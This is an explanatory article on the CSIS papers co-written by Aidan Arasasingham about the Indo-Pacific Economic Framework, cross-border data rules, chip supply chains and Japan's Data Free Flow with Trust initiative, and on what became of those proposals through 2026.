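# Aidan Arasasingham on Indo-Pacific technology cooperation: digital trade, data, AI and semiconductors

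## Who is Aidan Arasasingham, and what did the CSIS papers cover?

Aidan Arasasingham was a researcher in the Economics Program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, D.C. In 2022 and 2023, Arasasingham co-wrote papers on how the United States and its partners in Asia might agree on rules for digital trade, cross-border data and semiconductor supply. Most of them concern the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF), which President Joe Biden launched in May 2022 to bring the United States back into the region's economic diplomacy. Some of the papers also cover artificial intelligence, but only as one topic among many.

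Most of the public information about Arasasingham's career comes from the author notes at the end of the papers. Arasasingham was a program coordinator and research assistant through 2022, and a research associate by January 2023 and still in April. CSIS now lists Arasasingham as a former research associate and the Economics Program as a former program. The program's list of reports runs to September 2023 but includes nothing by Arasasingham after April. Searches by name found no CSIS biography and no later job, though there may have been one, since research associates' job changes are rarely announced.

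### The papers

Searches found eight publications by Arasasingham, all with co-authors from CSIS. Three of them appear more than once: Matthew Goodman, then the think tank's senior vice president for economics; William Reinsch, who held its Scholl Chair in International Business, a separate trade policy program; and Emily Benson, a fellow who worked with Reinsch.

- April 2022: for CSIS's *Regional Perspectives on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*, Goodman and Arasasingham interviewed officials from more than a dozen embassies about the coming initiative. The Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), Japan's trade promotion body, supported the work.
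- May 2022: CSIS's *Unpacking the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch*, with Benson, Goodman and Reinsch, is a question-and-answer analysis of the launch in Tokyo.
- About a week later: Reinsch gave over a column, CSIS's *Quick Take on the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Launch* (2022), to a shorter version by Arasasingham and Benson.
- June 2022: Arasasingham and Benson (2022), in *The IPEF gains momentum but lacks market access*, reworked the same analysis for East Asia Forum, a policy website.
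- 2 August 2022: Reinsch, Benson and Arasasingham (2022), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, assessed which allies the United States could best rely on for chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's lobby, and the chip designer Qualcomm supported the report.
- September 2022: CSIS's *IPEF Comes into Focus at LA Ministerial*, by the same four authors as the launch analysis, covers the opening of formal negotiations in Los Angeles.
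- 26 January 2023: for CSIS's *Domestic Perspectives on IPEF's Digital Economy Component*, the four interviewed American companies, labor unions and congressional offices about digital trade. The Embassy of Japan supported it.
- 13 April 2023: in CSIS's *Operationalizing Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT)*, Arasasingham and Goodman advised Japan on how to put into practice its 2019 proposal for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy, security and intellectual property. JETRO supported this one too.

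The second, third and fourth items share much of their text, so the list contains six distinct pieces of work. It excludes *Filling In the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework*, a January 2022 CSIS paper in the same series, because Goodman and Reinsch are its only credited authors. The later briefs refer back to that paper, but its proposals should be attributed to Goodman and Reinsch alone.

I found no paper under Arasasingham's name that is mainly about AI, cooperation between the United States and Japan on AI, or the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 group of advanced democracies drew up voluntary principles for AI developers. G7 leaders started that process in May 2023, a month after the last paper on the list, which partly explains the gap. CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* lists a June 2023 commentary on G7 AI governance, but it is by Hiroki Habuka. The closest material on broader technology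 cooperation between the United States and Japan is the brief on Japan's data proposal and the pages on Japan in the chip report.

### Whose views are these?

Every text has at least two authors, so none can be read as Arasasingham's views alone. The order of names is of limited help in judging who contributed most. The four-author papers list names alphabetically, which puts Arasasingham first regardless of contribution, while the chip report and the April 2022 brief list the senior author first. Reinsch gives one direct clue in the CSIS column, where he describes Arasasingham and Benson as "the two primary authors" of the launch analysis.

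Even there, a signer may not agree with every line. By the time IPEF launched, people at CSIS disagreed about whether digital trade should have its own negotiating track within it. The four authors described the disagreement in CSIS's launch analysis without taking a side. The Economics Program wanted a separate track so that the richer economies could reach a digital deal early without burdening poorer ones. The Scholl Chair thought this would remove what most attracted the richer economies to the general trade talks. Arasasingham worked for the Economics Program, and he and Goodman had recommended a separate track a month earlier, so he more likely favored one.

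CSIS says it takes no policy positions and that the views in its publications belong solely to the authors. The two 2023 briefs nevertheless present their recommendations as coming from CSIS programs ("The CSIS Economics Program recommends"). The accurate attribution is to Arasasingham and co-authors, not to Arasasingham alone or to CSIS.

Japanese government bodies provided funding for three of the four longer papers, and the American chip industry did so for the fourth. The shorter commentaries have no funding note. The sponsors had interests in the subject. Japan wanted the United States involved in writing the region's economic rules, and the April 2023 brief advises the Japanese government on its own proposal. Reinsch and colleagues warned against blanket export controls, meaning broad government limits on what chip firms may sell abroad, and a company like Qualcomm has reason to welcome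 that warning.

None of this shows that a sponsor shaped a conclusion. The acknowledgements credit the sponsors with support but not with any part in the writing, and Arasasingham and Goodman were willing to criticize Japan's proposal in the brief that JETRO supported, writing that its central word, "trust", still had no clear practical meaning. Funding probably helps explain which questions CSIS took up, and it is a reason to look for outside evidence when a recommendation suits the sponsor.

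### From the Trans-Pacific Partnership to IPEF

Most of the papers on IPEF begin with President Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) in January 2017. The TPP was a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, including the United States and Japan, that would have cut tariffs and set common rules on matters from labor to electronic commerce. The other eleven countries went ahead with a revised version, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which kept the digital rules that American negotiators had helped to write.

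The agreement was much weaker after the United States, its largest member, left. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, argues that developing countries have far less reason to adopt demanding standards when they no longer gain access to the American market in return. Meanwhile, other agreements without the United States filled the gap. China belongs to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes nearly all of East and Southeast Asia, and has applied to join the CPTPP, as an opinion article in The National, *The US is indicating it may not be serious about trade* (2023), pointed out.

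Biden's answer was the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), which he announced at the East Asia Summit in October 2021 and launched in Tokyo on 23 May 2022 with twelve partners: Australia, Brunei, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Fiji joined some days later. The fourteen members account for about 40 percent of the world's output and 28 percent of its trade in goods and services, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #9*. Taiwan had shown interest, but the United States left it out because other countries feared antagonizing China.

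The framework had four parts, or pillars, which two American agencies divided between them.

| Pillar | Name at the launch | Subjects | Lead agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Connected Economy | Labor, environment, digital economy, agriculture, transparency and good regulatory practice, competition policy, trade facilitation | Office of the US Trade Representative |
| Supply chains | Resilient Economy | Preventing and managing shortages | Department of Commerce |
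| Clean economy | Clean Economy | Infrastructure, clean energy, decarbonization | Department of Commerce |
| Fair economy | Fair Economy | Tax, anti-corruption | Department of Commerce |

A country could choose which pillars to join, but had to take on everything within each one. At the Los Angeles meeting in September 2022, the members added inclusivity and technical assistance to the trade pillar, bringing it to nine subjects. Arasasingham and co-authors noted in CSIS's account of the meeting that every member joined all four pillars except India, which stayed out of trade because of concerns about binding labor and environment provisions. Digital rules were part of the trade pillar, so a government interested only in those rules also had to negotiate over labor law and farm policy.

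### Why market access mattered

Market access means easier entry for foreign goods and services, usually through lower tariffs. Trade negotiators offer it in exchange for what they want from other countries. Goodman and Arasasingham explained in CSIS's April 2022 brief that each side usually arrives with requests and with offers to make in return. If Washington wants a partner to tighten its labor laws, it can offer to lower the tariff on that partner's clothing exports, which gives the partner's clothing manufacturers a reason to support the reform at home.

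IPEF offered no tariff cuts. *Is the US really committed to its new Indo-Pacific economic initiative?*, an article in The Strategist, attributed this to Congress, which would not have passed a trade deal. Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, presented the omission as a virtue and called tariff deals old-fashioned. The administration planned to conclude IPEF as one or more executive agreements, which need no vote in Congress. Goodman and Reinsch at CSIS thought that choice decided the outcome before talks began, because an agreement that never goes to Congress cannot change American law. IPEF therefore could not lower tariffs or alter American rules on data, and the other governments would be promising to do what the United States already did or wanted.

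Arasasingham and Benson saw some advantages in the design. It spared the administration a fight over ratification, and its loose structure made joining easy. But they thought Washington had given up its main incentive for partners to accept high standards, and would struggle to make them keep their commitments without enforcement mechanisms.

Seven Southeast Asian countries and India took part in the Tokyo launch, although the lack of tariff cuts had seemed likely to keep many governments away. But the twelve partners had agreed only to a first round of discussions about the scope of the talks, which required little of them, so the turnout did not show whether governments would accept binding rules without market access. The trade pillar would test that, and the members had still not finished it at the end of November 2023.

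### Digital rules and data localization

Digital trade is harder to classify as either a request or an offer, because some countries want the rules for their own sake. Companies in Singapore and Japan, for instance, would gain from common standards across the region. That made the digital part of IPEF one of the few parts that worked as an offer, at least to advanced economies.

American negotiators already had two models. One is the digital trade chapter of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), the successor to the North American Free Trade Agreement. The other is the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement of 2019. Both build on the digital rules of the TPP, and three commitments form their core:

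- Governments must let companies move data across borders for business purposes. They may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy reason, but no more than that reason requires.
- They may not make a company use or build data centers in the country as a condition of doing business there.
- They may not, as a rule, force a company to hand over the source code of its software, or the algorithms in it, in order to sell the product. Regulators and courts can still demand it for a specific investigation.

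These are binding obligations, and critics in American labor unions object to them for that reason.

Congress approved the USMCA with votes from both parties in the winter of 2019–20 (the January 2023 brief mistakenly gives 2018). The agreement with Japan was an executive agreement and never went before Congress. It does not prove that Washington can generally obtain strict digital rules without a vote and without offering much in return, because Japan had already accepted similar rules in the TPP. Indonesia or India would have had to make larger changes.

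The second commitment is a ban on data localization, a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country where a company collected it. One company that Arasasingham and co-authors interviewed for CSIS's January 2023 brief keeps its worldwide data in a single American state and considers being able to move data out of Indo-Pacific markets crucial for product safety. If such a company sold machines in a country that passed a localization law, it would have to rent or build servers there to hold local customers' records. If the law also barred copies from leaving the country, engineers in the United States could no longer compare a fault in one market with the same fault in another.

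Governments pass these laws to protect privacy, to give the police access to evidence or to encourage a local data industry. The number of such measures roughly doubled between 2017 and 2021. To show the economic cost, Arasasingham and co-authors cited an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, that a country loses 7 percent of its gross trade output over five years for each one-point rise in how tightly it restricts data. The foundation strongly supports free data flows, and its estimate covers data restrictions in general rather than localization laws alone.

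## What did Asian governments and American interest groups want from new digital trade rules?

Arasasingham and co-authors interviewed officials from Asian and Pacific governments while the Biden administration was still designing IPEF. Once the talks had begun, they interviewed American companies, unions and congressional offices. Nearly everyone was willing to discuss digital trade, but they disagreed about whether an agreement should require governments to let data cross borders.

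### What Asian governments told CSIS

Goodman and Arasasingham held their embassy interviews between January and March 2022, and consulted officials in Asian capitals and current and former American officials. Every government welcomed the renewed American interest in the region's economy. But many, especially CPTPP members, saw IPEF as second best to the United States joining the CPTPP or a similar agreement.

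Asian governments complained mainly that Washington was making many requests and few offers, according to CSIS's April 2022 brief. Officials expected pressure on labor law, carbon emissions, corruption and exports to China, without getting easier access to the American market in return. An official from a large Southeast Asian country said, "We do not think there are offers in any of the pillars." The imbalance also made it harder for governments to win support at home. Biden could sign IPEF without a vote in Congress, but some partners would have to take their commitments through their own legislatures, and another official said their government had no "ammo" to persuade people.

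The digital component gave Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand strong reasons to join IPEF, and an official from one of the advanced economies wanted it to be the framework's centerpiece. Many developing countries saw the digital rules as another American request. Some had too few specialists to negotiate them, and others had laws that a ban on data localization would force them to change. Several were more open to nonbinding principles if training and investment came with them.

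Goodman and Arasasingham made five recommendations to the administration:

- Offer other incentives in place of market access, such as money for infrastructure and clean energy.
- Invite a wide range of countries and let smaller groups negotiate more ambitious deals. The authors wrote that IPEF would count as a failure without at least two or three of Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines.
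- Make digital trade a separate pillar.
- Show that the framework would last, for example through a bipartisan resolution in Congress.
- Put a single senior official in charge.

### What American business, labor and Congress wanted

The second round of interviews for CSIS's January 2023 brief ran from October 2022 to January 2023. Nobody interviewed could name an existing digital agreement that fully satisfied them. Companies came closest to naming one, as they wanted IPEF to repeat the rules in the USMCA and the US agreement with Japan, and then go further. The brief quotes a December 2022 letter calling those two agreements a "floor". It attributes the letter to the US Department of Commerce, but the letter almost certainly came from the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby.

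Labor unions and consumer advocates worried about the "right to regulate", meaning Congress's freedom to pass new laws on technology without breaking a trade agreement. Suppose the United States promised not to demand companies' source code or algorithms, and Congress later wanted employers to disclose how their hiring software ranks applicants. The companies could argue that the new law violated the promise. The unions considered the exceptions in the existing agreements too narrow and wanted Congress to keep the option of restricting data transfers, requiring local storage or demanding source code. Neither the unions nor the consumer advocates objected to data crossing borders as such, but some feared that freer data flows would help companies move call center jobs abroad.

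The unions' case was stronger because the United States had no general federal privacy law and would have been accepting limits on regulation before deciding what to regulate. But the brief does not settle the legal dispute, because it does not examine whether any particular bill would have violated the USMCA.

Congress was also divided, and partly indifferent. Several senior members wanted strong digital rules, including Representative Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington State, but many other members and their staff barely knew the issue. This is hard to reconcile with the brief's conclusion that business, labor and Congress "all actively seek an affirmative digital agenda in IPEF". The brief also reports earlier that not all interviewees supported a regional agreement on digital trade.

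The authors recommended following the USMCA on data flows while taking account of domestic concerns, and submitting IPEF to Congress for approval. They also wanted Congress to pass a federal privacy law that session, but it did not. Their other proposals covered democratic values online, digital skills and common approaches to new technologies, including AI. They expected agreement to be easier on new technologies than on data flows.

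### How much can the interviews show?

Interviews like these are good evidence that certain objections existed and of the reasons people gave for them, but weak evidence of how common the objections were, because the authors chose whom to approach and published no list of participants or questions. They also usually wrote "many" or "several" without giving a count. The number of American participants is uncertain because the January 2023 brief gives "nearly three dozen" stakeholders in its summary and "over three dozen" in its main text. The authors held the interviews for that brief under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not identify who said it.

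Embassy officials also had a motive to complain, because they were about to negotiate with the United States and might have gotten a better offer by telling a well-connected Washington think tank that the existing one was poor. The Axios article *Biden's Indo-Pacific gambit puts trade back on the radar* quoted the finding that partners "remain perplexed" about IPEF without mentioning that it came from anonymous interviews.

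Andreyka Natalegawa and Gregory Poling of CSIS's Southeast Asia Program provide some outside support for the split over digital rules. For *The Indo-Pacific Economic Framework and Digital Trade in Southeast Asia*, written before the launch, they reviewed national laws and policies. They expected Indonesia and Vietnam, which both had local storage requirements, to resist American digital rules, and Singapore to welcome them. Their paper cites the April brief, so it is not fully independent of it, but the laws it describes are public.

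### Would Chinese or European rules fill the gap?

The January 2023 brief also predicted that Chinese and European rules would probably become Asia's default unless Washington soon offered a convincing plan. Natalegawa and Poling described the same three models. The American one favors open data flows, the European one prioritizes privacy and consumer protection, and the Chinese one treats data as a matter of national sovereignty and emphasizes local storage.

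The brief's interviews were with Americans, so they cannot support this prediction about what Asian governments would do. The national laws are better evidence, and they show European influence in particular. Thailand modeled much of its 2019 data protection act on the European Union's privacy law, and Indonesia was drafting a law with similar limits on data transfers. But these governments were moving in that direction before IPEF existed, so an American digital agreement might not have changed their course.

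Vietnam's case shows how little signing a trade agreement can achieve. Vietnam ratified the CPTPP, including its ban on data localization, but obtained side letters in which other members agreed not to challenge its cybersecurity law. Natalegawa and Poling thought the United States would have refused such a concession had it stayed in the agreement. They may be right, but Vietnam might then have asked for more in return or stayed out.

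### The dispute over a separate digital pillar

CSIS's Southeast Asia Program, like its Economics Program, wanted a separate pillar for digital trade and an early digital deal among willing countries. According to CSIS's May 2022 launch analysis, the administration instead agreed with the Scholl Chair and kept digital trade in the trade pillar to attract members.

Natalegawa and Poling thought this would attract hardly anyone. Their forecasts for the six largest Southeast Asian economies make the argument testable:

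| Country | Data rules in early 2022 | Forecast: trade pillar | Forecast: separate digital pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Strong privacy law, broad support for free data flows | Likely to join | Likely to join |
| Philippines | No limits on data flows | Unlikely | Probable |
| Malaysia | Personal data may go only to places with similar protection | Unlikely | Possible |
| Thailand | Limits on transfers of personal data | Unlikely | Possible |
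| Indonesia | Local storage for providers of public services | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Vietnam | Local storage under certain conditions | Unlikely | Unlikely |

All six joined the trade pillar, so five of the forecasts in the third column were wrong. This counts in the Scholl Chair's favor, but only modestly, because joining the talks did not commit a government to accept the result.

Goodman and Arasasingham had also been too pessimistic. In April 2022 they doubted that IPEF, as it then stood, would appeal to many countries beyond close American partners. A month later, seven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) joined the launch, including all five countries in their test. In the launch analysis, they and their co-authors counted this as a success, but noted that the administration had weakened the language to attract more members and that the White House fact sheet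 did not even mention negotiations.

After the September 2022 meeting in Los Angeles, EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, published a more basic objection that seeking common digital rules was a mistake. Most members already had some restriction on data transfers. India's central bank required local storage of payments data, and even the United States had localization rules for defense data. India had stayed out of the trade pillar partly because it was still writing its own privacy law. On this view, IPEF should have concentrated on training and investment in digital infrastructure, where Chinese companies were already active and welcome in much of Southeast Asia.

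That advice suits the developing countries in the April interviews, because they asked for much the same things. It would have offered less to Japan or Singapore, which wanted digital rules most. EU Cyber Direct also thought IPEF was unlikely to produce a digital trade deal in the short run. It was right, although the obstacle that stopped the talks was in Washington.

### The American retreat in 2023

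In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for its own proposals on data flows, data localization and source code in electronic commerce talks at the World Trade Organization. The statement from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2023) is dated 24 October, and American officials announced the change in Geneva the next day, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Reverses Course on WTO Digital Trade Talks* (2023). The official reason was to leave "enough policy space" for debates at home, as quoted in NCCU (2023), a bulletin from the trade law center of a university in Taipei. A labor federation official had earlier also called data flows "a policy space issue" in the CSIS interviews.

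Talks on parts of IPEF's digital text stopped as well. In early November, Senator Elizabeth Warren and eleven other members of Congress thanked Biden for the suspension. Marianas Variety's *U.S. suspends Indo-Pacific talks on key aspects of digital trade*, a Reuters report, quotes their complaint that those parts could "frustrate privacy, AI, civil rights and liberties" and other protections. The January 2023 brief had presented AI and privacy as subjects on which business and labor might find common ground, but these lawmakers cited them as reasons to suspend the talks.

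Supporters of digital trade rules were just as firm. John Murphy of the US Chamber of Commerce predicted "swift and painful" effects on American companies and their workers (Murphy 2023). DelBene, whom CSIS had listed as one such supporter, wrote to the trade representative with the Republican Darin LaHood to complain that the office had not consulted Congress enough and was giving China more influence over the rules (LaHood and DelBene 2023). Congress had approved such rules by 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

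Arasasingham and co-authors had therefore been right to warn that opposition at home could block the digital agreement. They had asked for closer consultation with labor and Congress to prevent this, but it is doubtful that consultation would have been enough, since the two sides wanted opposite things on data localization and source code.

The retreat also makes it hard to settle the argument over a separate pillar. The same office would probably have led the digital talks either way, and its change of policy would have stopped them. A separate pillar would have helped only if a small group had finished before October 2023, about a year after formal negotiations opened.

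### What became of IPEF?

The trade pillar remained unfinished, but the Department of Commerce completed the other three. The supply chain agreement took effect on 24 February 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *IPEF Supply Chain Agreement to Enter into Force Feb. 24*. Ministers signed the clean economy and fair economy agreements in Singapore on 6 June 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*. The Congressional Research Service's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity (IPEF)* (2024) notes that none of these agreements has the kind of dispute settlement found in free trade agreements.

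Palit and Faridi (2025), in *IPEF Regulations and their Impact on the Economic Security*, considered this remarkably fast for a group of such different economies and attributed it partly to shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Embassy officials interviewed in April 2022 had preferred the supply chain and clean energy pillars to the trade pillar because they could see benefits for their own countries, which may also help explain the speed.

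They had also doubted that IPEF would survive a change of president. "The hardest challenge for the IPEF will be making it durable," one told Goodman and Arasasingham. Trump had promised to kill the framework, but after returning to office in January 2025 he largely ignored it. Some partners still found it useful. South Korea ran a supply chain exercise on critical minerals under the IPEF agreement that October, though the American government would not discuss its own role, according to Inside Trade's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework news* (2025). Indonesia formally accepted the supply chain agreement the same autumn.

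By May 2026, the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, thought IPEF was losing relevance, according to KNN India's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework Losing Relevance Under Trump's Trade Approach* (2026). The Trump administration has pursued its own trade deals instead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* describes their main novelty as a focus on economic security, including promises to copy American tariffs or export controls against other countries.

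### ASEAN's own digital agreement

Southeast Asian governments meanwhile negotiated digital rules among themselves. ASEAN opened talks on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) on 3 September 2023 and had held fourteen rounds by October 2025, according to ASEAN (2025). Officials settled the last issues in May 2026. According to ASEAN (2026), the agreement covers subjects including data governance, privacy, electronic payments, digital identity and AI. All eleven members signed it in Manila on 14 November 2026.

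DEFA is legally binding and takes effect 180 days after signing, in mid-May 2027 (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries ready to share data in a particular sector could start together and let others join later, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. This resembles the advice in the April 2022 brief to let smaller groups go further, though nothing suggests that ASEAN took the idea from it.

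DEFA is evidence against the simple form of the prediction that Chinese or European rules would fill an American gap. ASEAN chose to write its own regional rules. It was not reacting to the American retreat, because the talks began seven weeks earlier and grew out of a plan ASEAN adopted in 2021. DEFA also shows that Indonesia and Vietnam will sign a binding digital agreement in some circumstances. They may have found this one easier to accept because it is more flexible than the USMCA, or because it opens neighboring markets to their companies.

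Some of the American dispute has reappeared in Southeast Asia. Civil society groups asked ASEAN to publish the text of its digital economy pact and to protect privacy, workers and governments' freedom to regulate (Liang, *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026) that the text was still not public on 15 November, the day after the signing. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the rules on data are closer to the American ban on localization or to the European practice of allowing transfers only under certain conditions.

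## What did Arasasingham propose for cross-border data, and where does AI come in?

In an April 2023 brief on Japan's proposal for Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), Arasasingham and Goodman advised Japan on how to keep data moving across borders without waiting for a global trade deal. They thought governments should keep their different privacy laws and build ways for data to pass between countries. The brief does not mention AI. The main statements on AI under Arasasingham's name are in the January 2023 brief on American views of IPEF and take up only a few paragraphs.

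### Abe's proposal and Japan's two tracks

Japanese Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed DFFT at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019. Most G20 leaders endorsed it in Osaka that June, though India did not. The G7 adopted a roadmap in 2021 and an action plan in 2022. The roadmap covered data localization, cooperation between regulators, government access to companies' data, and data sharing in priority sectors. When Japan took over the G7 presidency in 2023, governments still had not settled what DFFT required of them.

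Japan was pursuing the idea on two tracks, Arasasingham and Goodman explained in CSIS's April 2023 brief. On the trade track, it wrote promises about data into trade agreements, as it had already done with the United States and Britain. Arasasingham and Goodman thought more agreements with like-minded countries would be fairly easy, but binding rules among a wider group were unlikely. This was partly because the World Trade Organization (WTO), the G7, the G20 and other bodies were all discussing digital trade and none was in charge. China, the European Union and the United States had also each used their large markets to build conflicting systems. Above all, the Biden administration was sensitive to labor's objections, and the authors did not expect it to support binding rules "for the foreseeable future".

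They were right about Washington. In May 2023, Biden and the other G7 leaders still promised to work for an "ambitious outcome" in the WTO's electronic commerce talks by the end of the year, but in October the United States withdrew its main data proposals. Japan made progress without the United States. New data provisions in its trade agreement with the European Union took effect on 1 July 2024, according to Fujii and Muromachi.

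On the regulatory track, governments would aim for interoperability, meaning that their rules would work together without being identical. Arasasingham and Goodman called making the rules identical "an impossible task". Even interoperability would be difficult within the G7, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets conditions that other countries must meet before they can receive Europeans' personal data. The EU's highest court had already struck down two arrangements for sending such data to the United States.

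The authors made five recommendations to Japan:

1. Get the G7 to agree on a definition of "trust", and work out how it applies to particular kinds of data.
2. Make national systems interoperable instead of identical.
3. Build on two existing models: the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which certify companies, and a 2022 declaration on government access to data by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies.
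4. Choose one international organization to coordinate the work, with a permanent secretariat, a body for governments and an advisory body for everyone else.
5. Take advice from companies, researchers and civil society around the world.

### How certification works across two privacy laws

The CBPR system most clearly shows what the authors meant by interoperability. Suppose a Japanese retailer wants an American company to run its customer support. Japan has a general privacy law, but the United States has none at the federal level. Japanese law normally requires the retailer to get each customer's consent before sending personal data to another company abroad. The retailer doesn't need this consent if the destination country has equivalent protection or the receiving company has suitable safeguards.

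The American company can use the second exception by getting certified, which doesn't require either country to change its privacy law. It asks an accountability agent, an outside assessor approved by the system, to examine how it handles personal data. If the company passes, the retailer can rely on the certificate to send the customer records without asking each customer to consent to the transfer. If the American company later breaks its promises, it can lose the certificate, and the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue it for deceiving the public.

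The CBPR system began within Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a regional forum. In April 2022, Japan, the United States and several other members set up a separate body, the Global CBPR Forum, to open the system to the rest of the world. The Forum launched its global certificates on 2 June 2025. About 100 companies held them at the start, covering more than 2,000 entities including subsidiaries, according to the US International Trade Administration. On 12 December 2025, Japan's privacy regulator added the global version to its guidelines as a valid basis for transfers, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported.

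The arrangement fails if the retailer also holds records from customers in France. The European Union lets personal data flow to Japan because it considers Japanese protection equivalent to its own, but it sets conditions on sending the data onward. Proteus-Cyber's *Restrictions on onward transfers* reproduces the relevant part of the EU decision, which rules out the APEC certificates because they create no binding relationship between the sender in Japan and the recipient abroad. The retailer would need something else for the French records, such as a contract with the American company. It might then have to run two procedures for one customer database, or use the stricter one for everybody.

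### What the G7 did with the recommendations

The brief and the G7's later decisions match most closely on institutions. On 30 April 2023, about two weeks after the brief came out, G7 digital ministers endorsed an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP) to bring governments and outside experts together (*Ministerial Declaration*, 2023). In the declaration's annex on priorities, the G7 called the OECD "well-suited" to advance the work. G7 leaders endorsed the partnership in Hiroshima in May, and the OECD set up its DFFT Expert Community in December.

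The result has nearly all the parts that Arasasingham and Goodman asked for. As former digital minister Kono (2025) described it in *Data Free Flow With Trust*, the OECD provides a permanent secretariat, governments meet in one of its committees, and working groups bring in specialists from companies and universities. The main difference from their proposal is that the specialists run projects as well as giving advice.

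This is weak evidence that the brief influenced anyone, because Japan had already planned much of it. The authors reported that Tokyo wanted a secretariat at an existing organization, ideally one like the OECD, and was launching the IAP. A month earlier, Goodman had moderated a CSIS webinar on the subject with a Japanese trade ministry official and an OECD director. So their fourth recommendation mostly supported and refined their host government's plan.

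The G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)*, published on 1 December 2023, opens with a sentence on Abe's speech that closely matches one in Arasasingham and Goodman's brief, including the word "pitched" and the phrase "a new model for global data governance". The wording may come from the brief or from a source common to both texts. The sentence is background and contains none of their advice.

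The partnership has also not become the single coordinator they wanted. At an OECD meeting in May 2024, Japan sought a stronger committee structure for data governance, but ministers committed only to start discussing the options, according to the Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024* (2024). In March 2026 the expert groups still worked under the OECD's existing Digital Policy Committee. Even Japan splits the work between the Digital Agency, which leads the OECD projects, and the privacy regulator, which leads on personal data.

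The G7 also accepted interoperability, but it had already done so in 2022. In April 2023, its ministers again promised to look for "commonalities, complementarities, and elements of convergence" between national approaches. They followed only half of the advice on existing models, welcoming the OECD declaration on government access by name but referring to certification and "international privacy frameworks" without naming the CBPR. The EU's refusal to accept the APEC certificates for onward transfers may explain the omission.

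Outside experts have had a real part in the work. In December 2023, the G7 proposed four first projects:

- a public collection of countries' rules on data transfers;
- a study of obstacles in particular sectors, such as cross-border payments;
- examples of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations analyze data while revealing less about the people in it;
- publicity for the OECD principles on government access.

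By March 2026, the first three were under way and the OECD had added a project on health data, according to the Digital Agency's *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026). The agency also expected a project on data in supply chains.

Arasasingham and Goodman worried that the OECD's membership was too narrow, and Japan has tried to compensate by working with ASEAN. Under a program agreed in January 2025, Japan built a prototype database of Southeast Asian data laws and guidelines and interviewed companies about it. The database would help small exporters find out which rules apply to them, but it would not remove any of those rules.

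### Could anyone define "trust"?

The first recommendation had the least success, though the ministers followed part of it. They identified sectors where sharing data mattered most, such as health care, climate and transport. They also listed ways of building trust, including laws, voluntary frameworks, standards and technology, but did not define "trust".

Arasasingham and Goodman wanted a general definition of trust that included basic protections but was flexible enough to let different systems work together. I doubt that one was available. If the G7 had defined trust as privacy protection equivalent to European law, the United States would have failed, and so would the certificates that they recommended. If it had accepted any system that a government considers good enough for its own citizens, every G7 member would have passed, but so would China, and the ministers wanted to counter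 "authoritarian approaches". Arasasingham and Goodman offered no wording that would avoid both problems.

The leaders' communiqué (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2023) shows how hard a compromise would have been. The leaders opposed "unjustified obstacles" to data flows but distinguished them from their own measures in the public interest. They did not say how to tell the two apart, and a government that restricts data usually considers its reasons legitimate.

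The authors' suggestion to apply trust separately to each kind of data was more promising. The OECD declaration shows that governments can agree when the question is narrow enough. Its seven principles cover when and how governments may obtain data that companies hold. Fujii and Muromachi thought the declaration could play a significant role even though it is not binding. It does not address how companies should treat the data, which the CBPR certificates cover.

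Critics have continued to find DFFT vague or incomplete. Dale and Aizawa, in *Data Free Flow with Trust*, describe Japan as struggling to integrate democracy and human rights into its digital trade policy. Tan (2025), in *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, found that data governance remained fragmented and advised the G7 to build on existing regional agreements. Even the OECD's current introduction, *Data free flow with trust*, defines DFFT as a policy drive to promote the use of data while managing the concerns, which is too general for a company to use in deciding whether a transfer is allowed.

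Supporters can reply that DFFT does not need a definition to be useful. Kono thought it was valuable because it could "facilitate continuous discussions" about trust, and thought a single global set of data rules was impossible in the short term. The think tank ITIF, whose estimate of the cost of data restrictions CSIS had cited, also preferred small practical projects through the OECD to a new global organization.

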